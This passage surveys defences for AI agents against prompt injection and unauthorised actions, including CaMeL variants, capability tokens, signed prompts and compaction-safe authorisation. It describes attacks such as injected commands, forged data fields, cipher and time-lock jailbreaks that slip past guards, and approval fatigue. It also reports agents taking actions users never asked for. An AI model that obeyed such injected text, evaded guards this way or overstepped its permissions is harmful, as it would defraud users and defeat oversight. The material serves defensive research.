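In one demonstration, a user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarising job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a command to email them to an outsider. The lead agent had the records summarised and put the summary into a request to a notification agent. CaMeL had protected the plans of the first two agents, but the notification agent treated the lead agent as its user. Its privileged model therefore processed the attacker's command as part of a trusted request and added a step to email the outsider.

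Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends another into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions, which must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. It never sees the data, which travel separately with their labels. In the demonstration, the notification agent's instructions would be to send the attached text to Julie.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on five models succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The tests used no policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating instructions from data. Multi-CaMeL also uses CaMeL's interpreter and inherits its problem with untaken branches, so it may not always enforce that separation.

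### Policies about the order of events

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as a requirement to close every ticket that the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks such rules before the agent calls any tools. It converts the plan into a diagram of every possible path and uses a model checker, a program that searches all the paths for violations. For an agent that disconnects infected computers from a network, one rule is:

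AG(*disconnect* ⇒ *approval requested*)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires the agent to request approval before disconnecting a computer. If the model checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan.

The researchers wrote seven rules and seven plans that each broke one of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but gives little evidence of which system is safer overall. CaMeLoT could also check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance. Most of the other six depended on facts that the agent learns only while working, such as who can read a file.

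The approval rule requires only that the agent has asked for approval. In the researchers' example of a safe plan, the agent requests approval and then disconnects the computer without checking the answer.

### Attackers who adapt to these designs

Most of the results above come from fixed attacks, which made many earlier defences look much stronger than they were. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions. They tested PIGuard, one of the guards that Heimann and colleagues tested on contracts, with a GPT-4o-mini agent. It blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. CaMeL remained the most effective defence. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an injection can't defeat CaMeL if its policies are correct, because CaMeL doesn't judge the wording.

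This is good evidence that CaMeL resists attacks that rely on phrasing. But the attacker did not know which defence it faced, so it could not deliberately exploit the flaws in CaMeL's interpreter or look for a gap in a particular policy.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so the researchers wrote injections that presented the harmful action as already authorised. On a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attacks probably did worse than the fixed ones because they were weak, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have been less persuasive to the agent. The researchers sell security tools based on this kind of design. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed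 under attack from 45% to 27%.

### Agents that have to act on what they read

The main objection to these designs is that they prevent agents from doing what makes them useful. *Learning to Inject* (2026) makes this argument about CaMeL and similar systems, which choose their actions before reading anything, although an agent may learn what it needs to do only from a web page or an error message.

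AgentDojo may understate how much usefulness CaMeL loses when an agent has to change its plan along the way. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *DRIFT* (2025) reports that an ordinary agent completed 25.7% of such tasks and CaMeL completed none. Li and colleagues then wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful third-party instructions, such as a prompt to log in at checkout. CaMeL again lost much of its usefulness on these tasks.

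One reply is that better models can anticipate more possibilities when they write a plan. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1. Better models will probably continue to help with tasks whose steps a planner could foresee, but they can't help when only the document contains those steps, unless the planner writes a branch for every tool.

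DRIFT instead lets the plan change. When the agent wants to take an unplanned step, a language model judges whether the step fits the user's request. With this design, DRIFT completed 17.8% of the tasks on which CaMeL scored zero. But attackers can again try to manipulate a model's judgement. Ma and colleagues' adapted attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as fixed ones, although at most 9% of the time. DRIFT also did badly on Li and colleagues' harder tasks.

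A designer can also have the agent ask the user before it takes a step that a document suggested. This keeps the decision with someone entitled to make it, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who receive many such requests start approving them without checking. An attacker can also try to deceive the user instead of the agent.

The objection matters more for some tasks than others. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before it can choose its actions. Only 5% of the office tasks required this, compared with 44% of the banking tasks, many of which involve bills or letters. The purchasing assistant can summarise contracts almost as well under a strict design as without one. But if it has to pay whatever amount is due under a contract, these designs either block the payment or leave it open to fraud.

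## Verifying authority outside the model

The company's software can check in the finance department's records whether the finance director approved an invoice, so no model has to judge the contract's wording. How much such a check establishes depends on which of these questions it answers:

- Who sent the message?
- Has anyone altered it?
- Was the sender entitled to ask for this?
- Is what the message says true?

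### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature deals with the sender and with alteration. The supplier creates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to its customers. To sign a notice *m*, its software computes a hash, *H*(*m*), a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes a single character, and combines it with the private key:

*s* = Sign(*H*(*m*), private key)

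The company recomputes the hash from the notice it received and uses the public key to check that *s* matches. An attacker cannot feasibly produce a matching *s* without the private key, so a match shows that someone with that key signed exactly this text. The company can attribute the signature to the supplier only if it has the right public key and the supplier has kept the private key secret.

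A signature does not prove that the signer has the right to make a request or is telling the truth. It also stays valid indefinitely, so a signed notice needs a date or serial number that lets the recipient detect when an old one is resent.

### A signed change of bank details

Suppose the company receives a correctly signed notice that the supplier has moved to a new bank account. If the notice is true and the company ignores it, the next payment goes to a closed account. But an attacker with access to the supplier's mailbox could send the same notice, and so could a sales representative who has no authority over the supplier's banking.

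The company can check the signature on the notice. It can also consult the list of people who may change the supplier's bank details, which the two companies agreed on when they signed their contract. And it can phone the supplier's accounts department on a number it already has, not one given in the notice.

| Who sent the notice | Signature | List of authorised people | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
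| The supplier's finance director, honestly | Passes | Passes | Confirms the change |
| An attacker with the director's mailbox but not the signing key | Fails | Passes, if the attacker writes as the director | Exposes the fraud |
| An attacker with the mailbox and the key | Passes | Passes | Exposes the fraud |
| A sales representative, signing under their own name | Passes | Fails | Exposes the problem if accounts knows of no change |
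| The finance director, giving a personal account | Passes | Passes | Exposes the fraud only if a colleague answers and knows the real account |

A signature stops a mailbox attack if the supplier keeps its key on a separate device, because the attacker can then send mail but not sign it. If the mail software signs everything automatically, the attacker's notice also gets a valid signature. The list stops the sales representative only if each employee has their own key, because a single company-wide key would not show who had signed.

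### Signing an agent's own instructions

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply signatures to the instructions that an agent produces as it works. When an agent breaks a request into smaller ones, each new prompt carries a signature, the signature of the prompt it came from, the user's original request and a policy. The policy lists what the prompt may and may not touch:

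allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

forbidden(child) = forbidden(parent) ∪ forbidden(tool) ∪ forbidden(organisation)

Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about this scheme. Permissions never grow from one prompt to the next, a prohibition carries over to every later prompt, the chain has a maximum length, and no combination of tools can reach something the original request prohibited. The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the definitions. The theorems are still useful because, if the employee's request prohibits payments, nothing in the contract can lead to a prompt that permits one.

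The policy provides more of the protection than the signature does. The agent signs new prompts with its own key, so a prompt it writes after a contract has misled it will still carry a valid signature. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and that it will enforce even a bad policy.

They also report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false positives, but they describe only one representative attack per category and don't say how many they tried. To catch rephrased attacks, the system relies partly on an optional language model that scores how far a prompt has drifted from the user's request. That score is a judgement, not a cryptographic check. They built the system on a platform that shares its name with Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security.

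### Permission for one action

A company can record each approval in a form that ordinary code can check, so that it doesn't have to rely on the assistant's judgement about what was approved. A finance clerk might approve a payment of €8,200 to the supplier's account on file, for one invoice, once, before Friday. When the assistant calls the payment tool, the code compares the call with that record, which the assistant can read but not write. If the only evidence of approval were a sentence in the contract, the code would reject the payment because there would be no matching record. It would also reject a larger amount, a different account or a second payment.

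*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds such checks with capabilities, the remedy Hardy recommended for the confused deputy. A policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token for each tool call, and a gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the tool. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The recipient must also appear in trusted material, such as the user's request, so an account number found only in a supplier's email would fail.

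On AgentDojo's 949 attack cases, AGENTCAP reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which no check on tools can prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy did not cover. For example, the sample banking policy restricts the recipient but not the amount. Suresh and Gao ran each test once and have not yet tested AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to the policy.

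Deciding what each token should permit is harder than writing the code to enforce it, which can be short. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a program of about 160 lines that checks short-lived tokens on every tool call. It blocked all four threats tested, including stolen tokens and a compromised sub-agent.

Single-use tokens can't always prevent duplicate payments. Suppose a user confirms a $500 transfer and it goes through, but the bank's acknowledgement gets lost. The agent requests the transfer again, the system treats this as a new request and issues a new token, and the user pays twice. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) simulated uncertain outcomes like this in 10,152 runs, and the agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of them. When the acknowledgement was lost, the rate was 58%.

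Their system, CapLease, counts uses of the user's confirmation instead of uses of a token. A permanent ledger ties the confirmation to the exact action and its arguments. It marks the permission as issued, then as prepared just before the payment, then as committed once the bank returns a receipt. A repeated request finds the existing entry and gets no new permission. If the user has approved *b* payments, CapLease guarantees that:

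payments made ≤ payments started ≤ permissions issued ≤ *b*

The limit on payments made holds only if the bank recognises a retry by its reference number and does not pay again. The guarantee also requires that the ledger never loses entries and that CapLease receives correct information about tools and sources. With correct information, none of 9,584 security test cases led to an unsafe action. When Xu and colleagues gave a read-only label to tools that make changes, 97% did, and when they labelled outside text as coming from the user, 94% did.

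### When a summary replaces the user's words

During compaction, an agent's software replaces earlier turns with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

Compaction undermines any defence that works out an agent's permissions from the user's latest message, because the defence can mistake the summary of the conversation for that message. One such defence is Progent, which uses a model to write permission rules based on the user's request. In one example, a user asks about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work.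 The rule-writing model mistakes this for the user's request and permits exactly one payment, to the attacker.

Progent normally generates its rules once per session. Fei and colleagues had it generate new rules for each request, because the agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks with fixed rules, compared with 41 with new ones. Their results therefore apply to a modified Progent. Codex's own reviewer also checks each action against what the user has authorised.

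In another test, the attack worked without an injected instruction. The user gave their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. Rules based on the user's own words never allowed it. The newer summarising models had flagged nearly all the injected instructions in earlier tests, but they rarely flagged a plain account number, because it looks the same in an honest notice.

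In Fei and colleagues' remedy, the agent receives the summary, while the model that writes the rules receives only the user's own messages. When a message arrives, the software attaches a code computed with a secret key that the agent can't read. When the conversation is compacted, the software copies these messages word for word and records their number and order. If anyone has altered, repeated, reordered or removed a message, the agent gets no permissions. The count matters because the user may have narrowed or cancelled a permission later in the conversation, and an attacker could undo that change by leaving the message out.

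They prove that the rule-writing model receives either the user's complete messages or nothing, as long as the keys and counters stay out of the agent's reach. In 40 attacked sessions, no attack succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. With the summary supplied as tool output and the new check in place, the agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks. It completed 18 with the summary supplied the same way but without the check, so the check did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Without compaction, it completed 27.

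These were replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has built the full design into a commercial agent. OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026, so that its reviewer attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested their own version of that filter. It worked as well as their full design within a single process, but it accepted old or relocated messages that an attacker replayed through a file the agent could write to. Neither approach helps if the user pastes the attacker's text into a message, or asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives. Preventing the second attack requires a way to authenticate the notice.

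### Forged data fields

A model can also misread information that the software has recorded correctly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, exploited the way tools present results as labelled fields, such as an email's sender, subject and body. The mail server fills in the sender, but the attacker writes the body and makes it imitate the punctuation and labels of a second email, apparently from a colleague. The model may then read the message as two emails, although a conventional program would still read it as one.

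Models accepted inexact forgeries, including fields with the wrong quotation marks or even dollar signs in their place. The forgeries succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in JSON, a common data format, across six models that have all since been superseded.

The researchers then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo. An agent running GPT-5.2 followed ordinary injected instructions 0.2% of the time, but attacks using forged data succeeded against it 49.1% of the time.

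| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to genuine field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 0% | 36.5% |

Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the forgeries. The random codes work because an attacker can't predict them, but they did not stop the attacker from adding a fake transaction to a list the agent was totalling. Under CaMeL's strictest setting, a forged sender keeps the label of the email body that contains it.

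The purchasing company therefore gains little from verifying a sender if it then takes the sender's name from a model's output. The code that checks the list of authorised people should take the name directly from the verified signature.

### What the person approving has to see

If no record settles whether an action is authorised, the software can ask a person, but that person needs evidence that does not come from the agent. Choi and colleagues posted a comment on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with forged fields attributing a fix to the project's maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all asked the user before running the command, but they also displayed the agent's mistaken explanation that the maintainer had recommended it. A user who relied on that explanation would have made the same mistake. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm a click without identifying what would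 be clicked.

Even an accurate description of the next step can leave out what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name looks normal.

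The researchers' display shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the file was built from full invoice rows. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the recorder never uses the agent's account of its actions. The researchers compared this display with three simpler ones, assigning 20 volunteers to each. Every volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

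| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them better may also have helped, but the adjusted improvement of about 8 points had a 95% interval running from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the test were unsafe, whereas at work nearly all are legitimate, so reviewers may look less carefully. The display also depends on the software detecting the problem, which it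 did for 89% of violations in a separate test.

### How often people approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

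Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not protecting their own code. But less care from the start would not easily explain the decline within sessions, which fits the idea that frequent requests wear down attention. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests.

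People also approve many unrequested actions in everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. When a model forwarded only the actions it classified as doubtful, people allowed 46%.

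A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so the rules did not settle most decisions in advance. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Not every approval was a mistake, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass and no real money was involved. Yan also recruited some of this group separately, which makes the comparison with the other groups less reliable.

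Some users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

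A company would do better to let code handle routine payments that match a record and save human approval for rare events, such as a change of bank details.

### What verification costs

Many suppliers have no signing keys, and a small company can't make its suppliers adopt them. If it rejected every unsigned notice, it would reject most genuine ones. It can phone suppliers to check notices instead, or have them log in to a website to update their details, but both take staff time. The company also has to keep its lists of authorised people up to date, because someone who has left a supplier may still have a working key.

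The checks take almost no computing time. Each AGENTCAP check took less than a fifth of a millisecond, and CapLease's full sequence averaged about one millisecond. People cause most of the delay, since a phone call about bank details may take until the next day. Some technical safeguards are also slower. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, warns that requiring several signatures or special security hardware may be too slow for high-frequency financial operations.

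Verification is weakest against someone who holds valid credentials. An attacker who has stolen an employee's login can type a payment request that every system treats as the employee's own words, and Fei and colleagues' design would preserve it. Short expiry times and quick cancellation of stolen keys give such an attacker less time. The company can also require a second person to approve large payments, and hold the first payment to any new account for a few days so the supplier can object.

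## Proofs that no safeguard can be complete

A company can phone a supplier to confirm new bank details, but it can't manually check everything its agents read. Since 2025, four groups of researchers have published proofs that certain kinds of safeguard must sometimes fail. Each proof depends on assumptions, and a company can often build a system that doesn't meet them, so that the proof doesn't apply.

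### A genuine order and a perfect forgery

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is about an agent that receives identical information in two different situations. Suppose a company's agent deletes old email on a schedule, and a message arrives ordering the company to preserve documents for a lawsuit. A court may have sent the order, or a thief may have forged it to keep old messages on the server long enough to steal them. Every check the agent has gives the same result in both situations.

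Let *q* be the probability that the agent suspends the deletions. It must be the same in both situations, because the agent has nothing on which to base a different choice. The agent is wrong with probability *q* if the order is a forgery and 1 − *q* if it is genuine, so:

*P*(error if forged) + *P*(error if genuine) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

An agent that obeys nine times out of ten will be wrong about 90% of the forgeries and 10% of the genuine orders. However often the agent obeys, at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because the proof assumes nothing about how the agent decides.

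The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it assumes a pair of situations that the agent can't tell apart and does not show that such pairs always exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, but they expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can invent endless claims and each check covers only some of them. This prediction is plausible but unproven. Companies can also add checks, or stop their agents from acting on claims that nobody can check.

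In the preservation example, the company's lawyers could look up the case in the court's records, or phone the court on a number they already have. If this reveals whether the order is genuine, the agent no longer has the same information in both situations, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem also applies to only one action at a time. The agent could pause the deletions for a day and ask the legal department without risking either error, because pausing would be reasonable whether or not the order is genuine. Some requests have no such cautious first step. For example, the agent can't undo sending someone a confidential file.

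Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also take the right action in each situation as given. Lawyers might disagree about whether a company should stop deleting email after an informal letter from an opponent, and the theorem can't settle that.

### What each mistake costs

The theorem weights the two error rates equally, but one kind of mistake may cost much more than the other. Suppose 1 in 1,000 payment requests is forged, and the agent can't tell which. Paying a forged request costs the company €500,000, while refusing a genuine one costs it €100 in delay and extra work.

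| Policy | Calculation | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every request | 0.001 × €500,000 | €500 |
| Refuse every request | 0.999 × €100 | €99.90 |
| Run a reliable check costing €20 | €20 | €20 |

Paying a random share of the requests would cost between €99.90 and €500, so it would never cost less than refusing them all, and the check costs less than either.

These results depend on how common forgeries are. Paying every request would be cheaper than refusing every request if fewer than about 1 in 5,000 were forged, and cheaper than checking them if fewer than 1 in 25,000 were. However, criminals would probably send more forgeries to a company known to pay without checking.

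The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it missed 10% of forgeries but never rejected a genuine request, the average cost would be €20 for the check plus €50 in losses, less than the €99.90 cost of refusing everything. Refusing everything would be cheaper only if the check missed more than about 16% of forgeries.

### Filters that are much faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, for some models, a filter that screens prompts before the model reads them cannot detect every harmful prompt if it runs much faster than the model. Most of the filters that companies use are much smaller and faster than the models they protect.

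The proof hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and using more computers in parallel doesn't help. In the version that the proof uses, which dates from 1996, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, then picks a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is:

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

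To find it, a solver squares *r* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, then repeats both steps on the result until it has done *t* squarings. For example, with the primes 5 and 11, *n* is 55. If *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, ten squarings give 16.

The creator knows the primes, so they can take a shortcut. They replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24. They then calculate 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. The shortcut saves little work here, but in a real puzzle *t* might be a billion, while the creator would need only a few thousand multiplications for an *n* of about 600 digits.

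The proof assumes that nobody can solve the puzzle much faster without knowing the primes. Cryptographers often rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved this one. A large enough quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle, though newer versions, based on a different mathematical problem, may withstand one.

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle, encrypts a harmful request with the solution as the key, and disguises the result as a string of random digits.
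2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each word it writes. The attacker supplies the disguised puzzle in their place and has the model write an innocent-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem.
3. The filter reads the prompt. It could distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one only by solving the puzzle, which would take too long.
4. The target model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

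Ordinary models do not perform the last step. Ball and colleagues built a special model that does, and they describe its behaviour as contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

Ball and colleagues argue that one bad model is enough to support their conclusion, because a regulator or customer who can't inspect a model has to allow for the possibility that it behaves like the constructed one. This is a good argument against certifying a filter without examining the model it protects, but a weak reason to think that a particular company's model will solve hidden puzzles.

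Simpler attacks that use the same principle do work on real systems. The 2026 conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, reports a test of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two small guards. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and 88% when a cipher shifted each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. For ShieldGemma, the rate rose from 79% to 92%. These figures count prompts that passed the guard, whether or not a model then answered them.

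Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues carried out the full attack with a similar cipher. According to Quanta Magazine, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok decoded the prompts and gave the forbidden answers. However, text in a cipher looks odd, so a filter could reject it without decoding it. The time-lock attack doesn't have this weakness, but no one appears to have shown it working on an ordinary model.

The theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in such a filter, because a company with one that capable and trustworthy could use it instead of the model. But a model acting as a guard may detect an injection that it would follow as an agent, as in the *BrowseSafe++* tests.

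Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on filters that inspect a model's answers, and this one holds even for filters more powerful than the model. Their proof uses a specially constructed model and measure of harm. The measure takes far longer to compute than either the model or the filter can run. They point out that filtering answers is easy when harm is easy to recognise. A payment with no matching approval on record is easy to recognise, so this limit does not rule out the payment checks described earlier.

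### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied wrappers, which they define as functions that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. Let *D*(*x*) be the rewritten version of prompt *x*, and let *f*(*x*) measure how unsafe the model's response to *x* would be. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. Bhatt and colleagues proved that a wrapper can't have all three of these properties:

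- It is continuous, so a small change to the prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten version.
- It preserves utility, so *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt.

The proof also requires that *f* is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

Suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that each number is its own score, and that the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Since it can't make a sudden jump, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. The score there is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. A wrapper that changed every number of 0.5 or more to 0 would be complete and preserve every safe prompt, but it would not be continuous.

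Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The basic result guarantees only a response exactly at the threshold, which they acknowledge could be as harmless as a polite refusal. They also proved that a region of unsafe prompts can remain unsafe, but only if the score rises more steeply near the threshold than the wrapper can lower it.

The paper states that the impossibility still holds even if the wrapper may change the scores of safe prompts by up to a small amount ε. But this version guarantees only that some rewritten prompt will score at least τ − ε, which can still be safe. In the numerical example, a wrapper could leave everything up to 0.4 unchanged and change anything higher to 0.4. This wrapper would be continuous and complete, and would change no safe prompt's score by more than 0.1. A designer willing to alter borderline prompts slightly can therefore avoid the trilemma.

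#### Is text a connected space?

Real prompts are sequences of tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between "pay" and "pray". The space of prompts is therefore not connected, and a wrapper on it can have all three properties. If there were only two possible prompts, one safe and one unsafe, the wrapper could replace the unsafe one with the safe one.

Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where the trilemma holds. That is correct, but the prompt that the wrapper fails to fix may exist only between real prompts, where nobody could type it. On their website, The Defense Trilemma, they add that a wrapper is effectively continuous if it works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. This reply is better for such wrappers, but an attacker still has to supply words and can't choose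 the numbers freely.

They also proved a version for finite sets of prompts, which needs no assumption about continuity or connectedness. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is not much of a defect, because such a defence works by replacing attacks with harmless prompts. Operators should record the original prompt before the wrapper runs, because the model never receives a prompt that the wrapper replaces.

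#### Do real defences fit?

*The Defense Trilemma* lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with this structure in its introduction, but its statement of scope excludes blocklists, discrete classifiers, and systems that may reject a prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the guards tested on contracts, web pages and résumés, because they flag anything scoring above a threshold. It also doesn't cover training, output filters, or human review. It best fits a tool that paraphrases suspicious prompts, and only if the tool makes no abrupt changes.

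The accompanying experiments are consistent with the theorem but add little support. Bhatt and colleagues arranged prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirect they were and how much they invoked authority. Of the 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. The first wrapper left the prompts unchanged, so all 66 cells stayed unsafe. A second, continuous wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer. The three cells that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did so, but 65 others were also unsafe. Of the wrappers they tried that could make abrupt changes, one that moved prompts up to eight grid steps left no unsafe cells.

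### Rice's theorem and the perfect guard

A perfect guard on a model's outputs blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce every possible finite string of characters, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always work out, in a finite time, whether an output is forbidden.

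A program can enforce a ban on a list of phrases by searching for them, but a ban on writing programs that would ever email the company's customer list to a stranger is undecidable. By a version of Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given property concerning what it does when run, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program *A*, we can write a second program *B* that runs *A* in isolation and emails the customer list if *A* ever stops. Then *B* is harmful exactly when *A* stops. A guard that could always classify *B* correctly would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such guard exists. Rice's theorem originally concerned the results programs return, but a program can do harm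 without ever finishing, so Amer and colleagues adapted the theorem to the actions programs take.

If a policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Using a larger language model as the guard doesn't change this.

#### No average error rate

Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare in practice, and Amer and colleagues warn that their theorem gives no minimum for the average error rate. Suppose a finite set of outputs accounts for all but one in a million of those the model produces. A guard that passes exactly the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one at most once per million outputs. This proves that such a guard exists, but not that anyone knows how to build it.

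Real models also have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, if only as an enormous table listing the right answer for each output. No general method exists for building that table when the policy is undecidable, but a practical guard might still be possible for a particular policy and model.

A low average error rate offers limited comfort when an attacker chooses the outputs. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss when this happens. Amer and colleagues point out that:

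average loss per use ≥ ασλ

If 1 use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, attackers succeed 5% of the time, and each success costs at least €500,000, the average loss is at least €25 per use. A company has to measure or estimate these three figures because the theorem doesn't provide them.

#### Documents and actions

Amer and colleagues proved a result similar to the claim that no algorithm can always detect prompt injection, but only for an idealised reader that carries out any program encoded in a message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. They caution that an agent which reads documents is not such a reader. The proof therefore does not cover these agents, although a document can lead an agent to do harm much as a program can lead a computer to.

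They also proved that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions. It can let program *B* run and stop it when it tries to email the customer list, without having to predict whether *B* ever will. The monitor has to see every action in time to stop it, and someone has to specify the forbidden actions. If the harm lies in the content of a message, such as a misleading summary, the monitor has to judge that content and may face an undecidable question again.

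### Which proofs matter for authority

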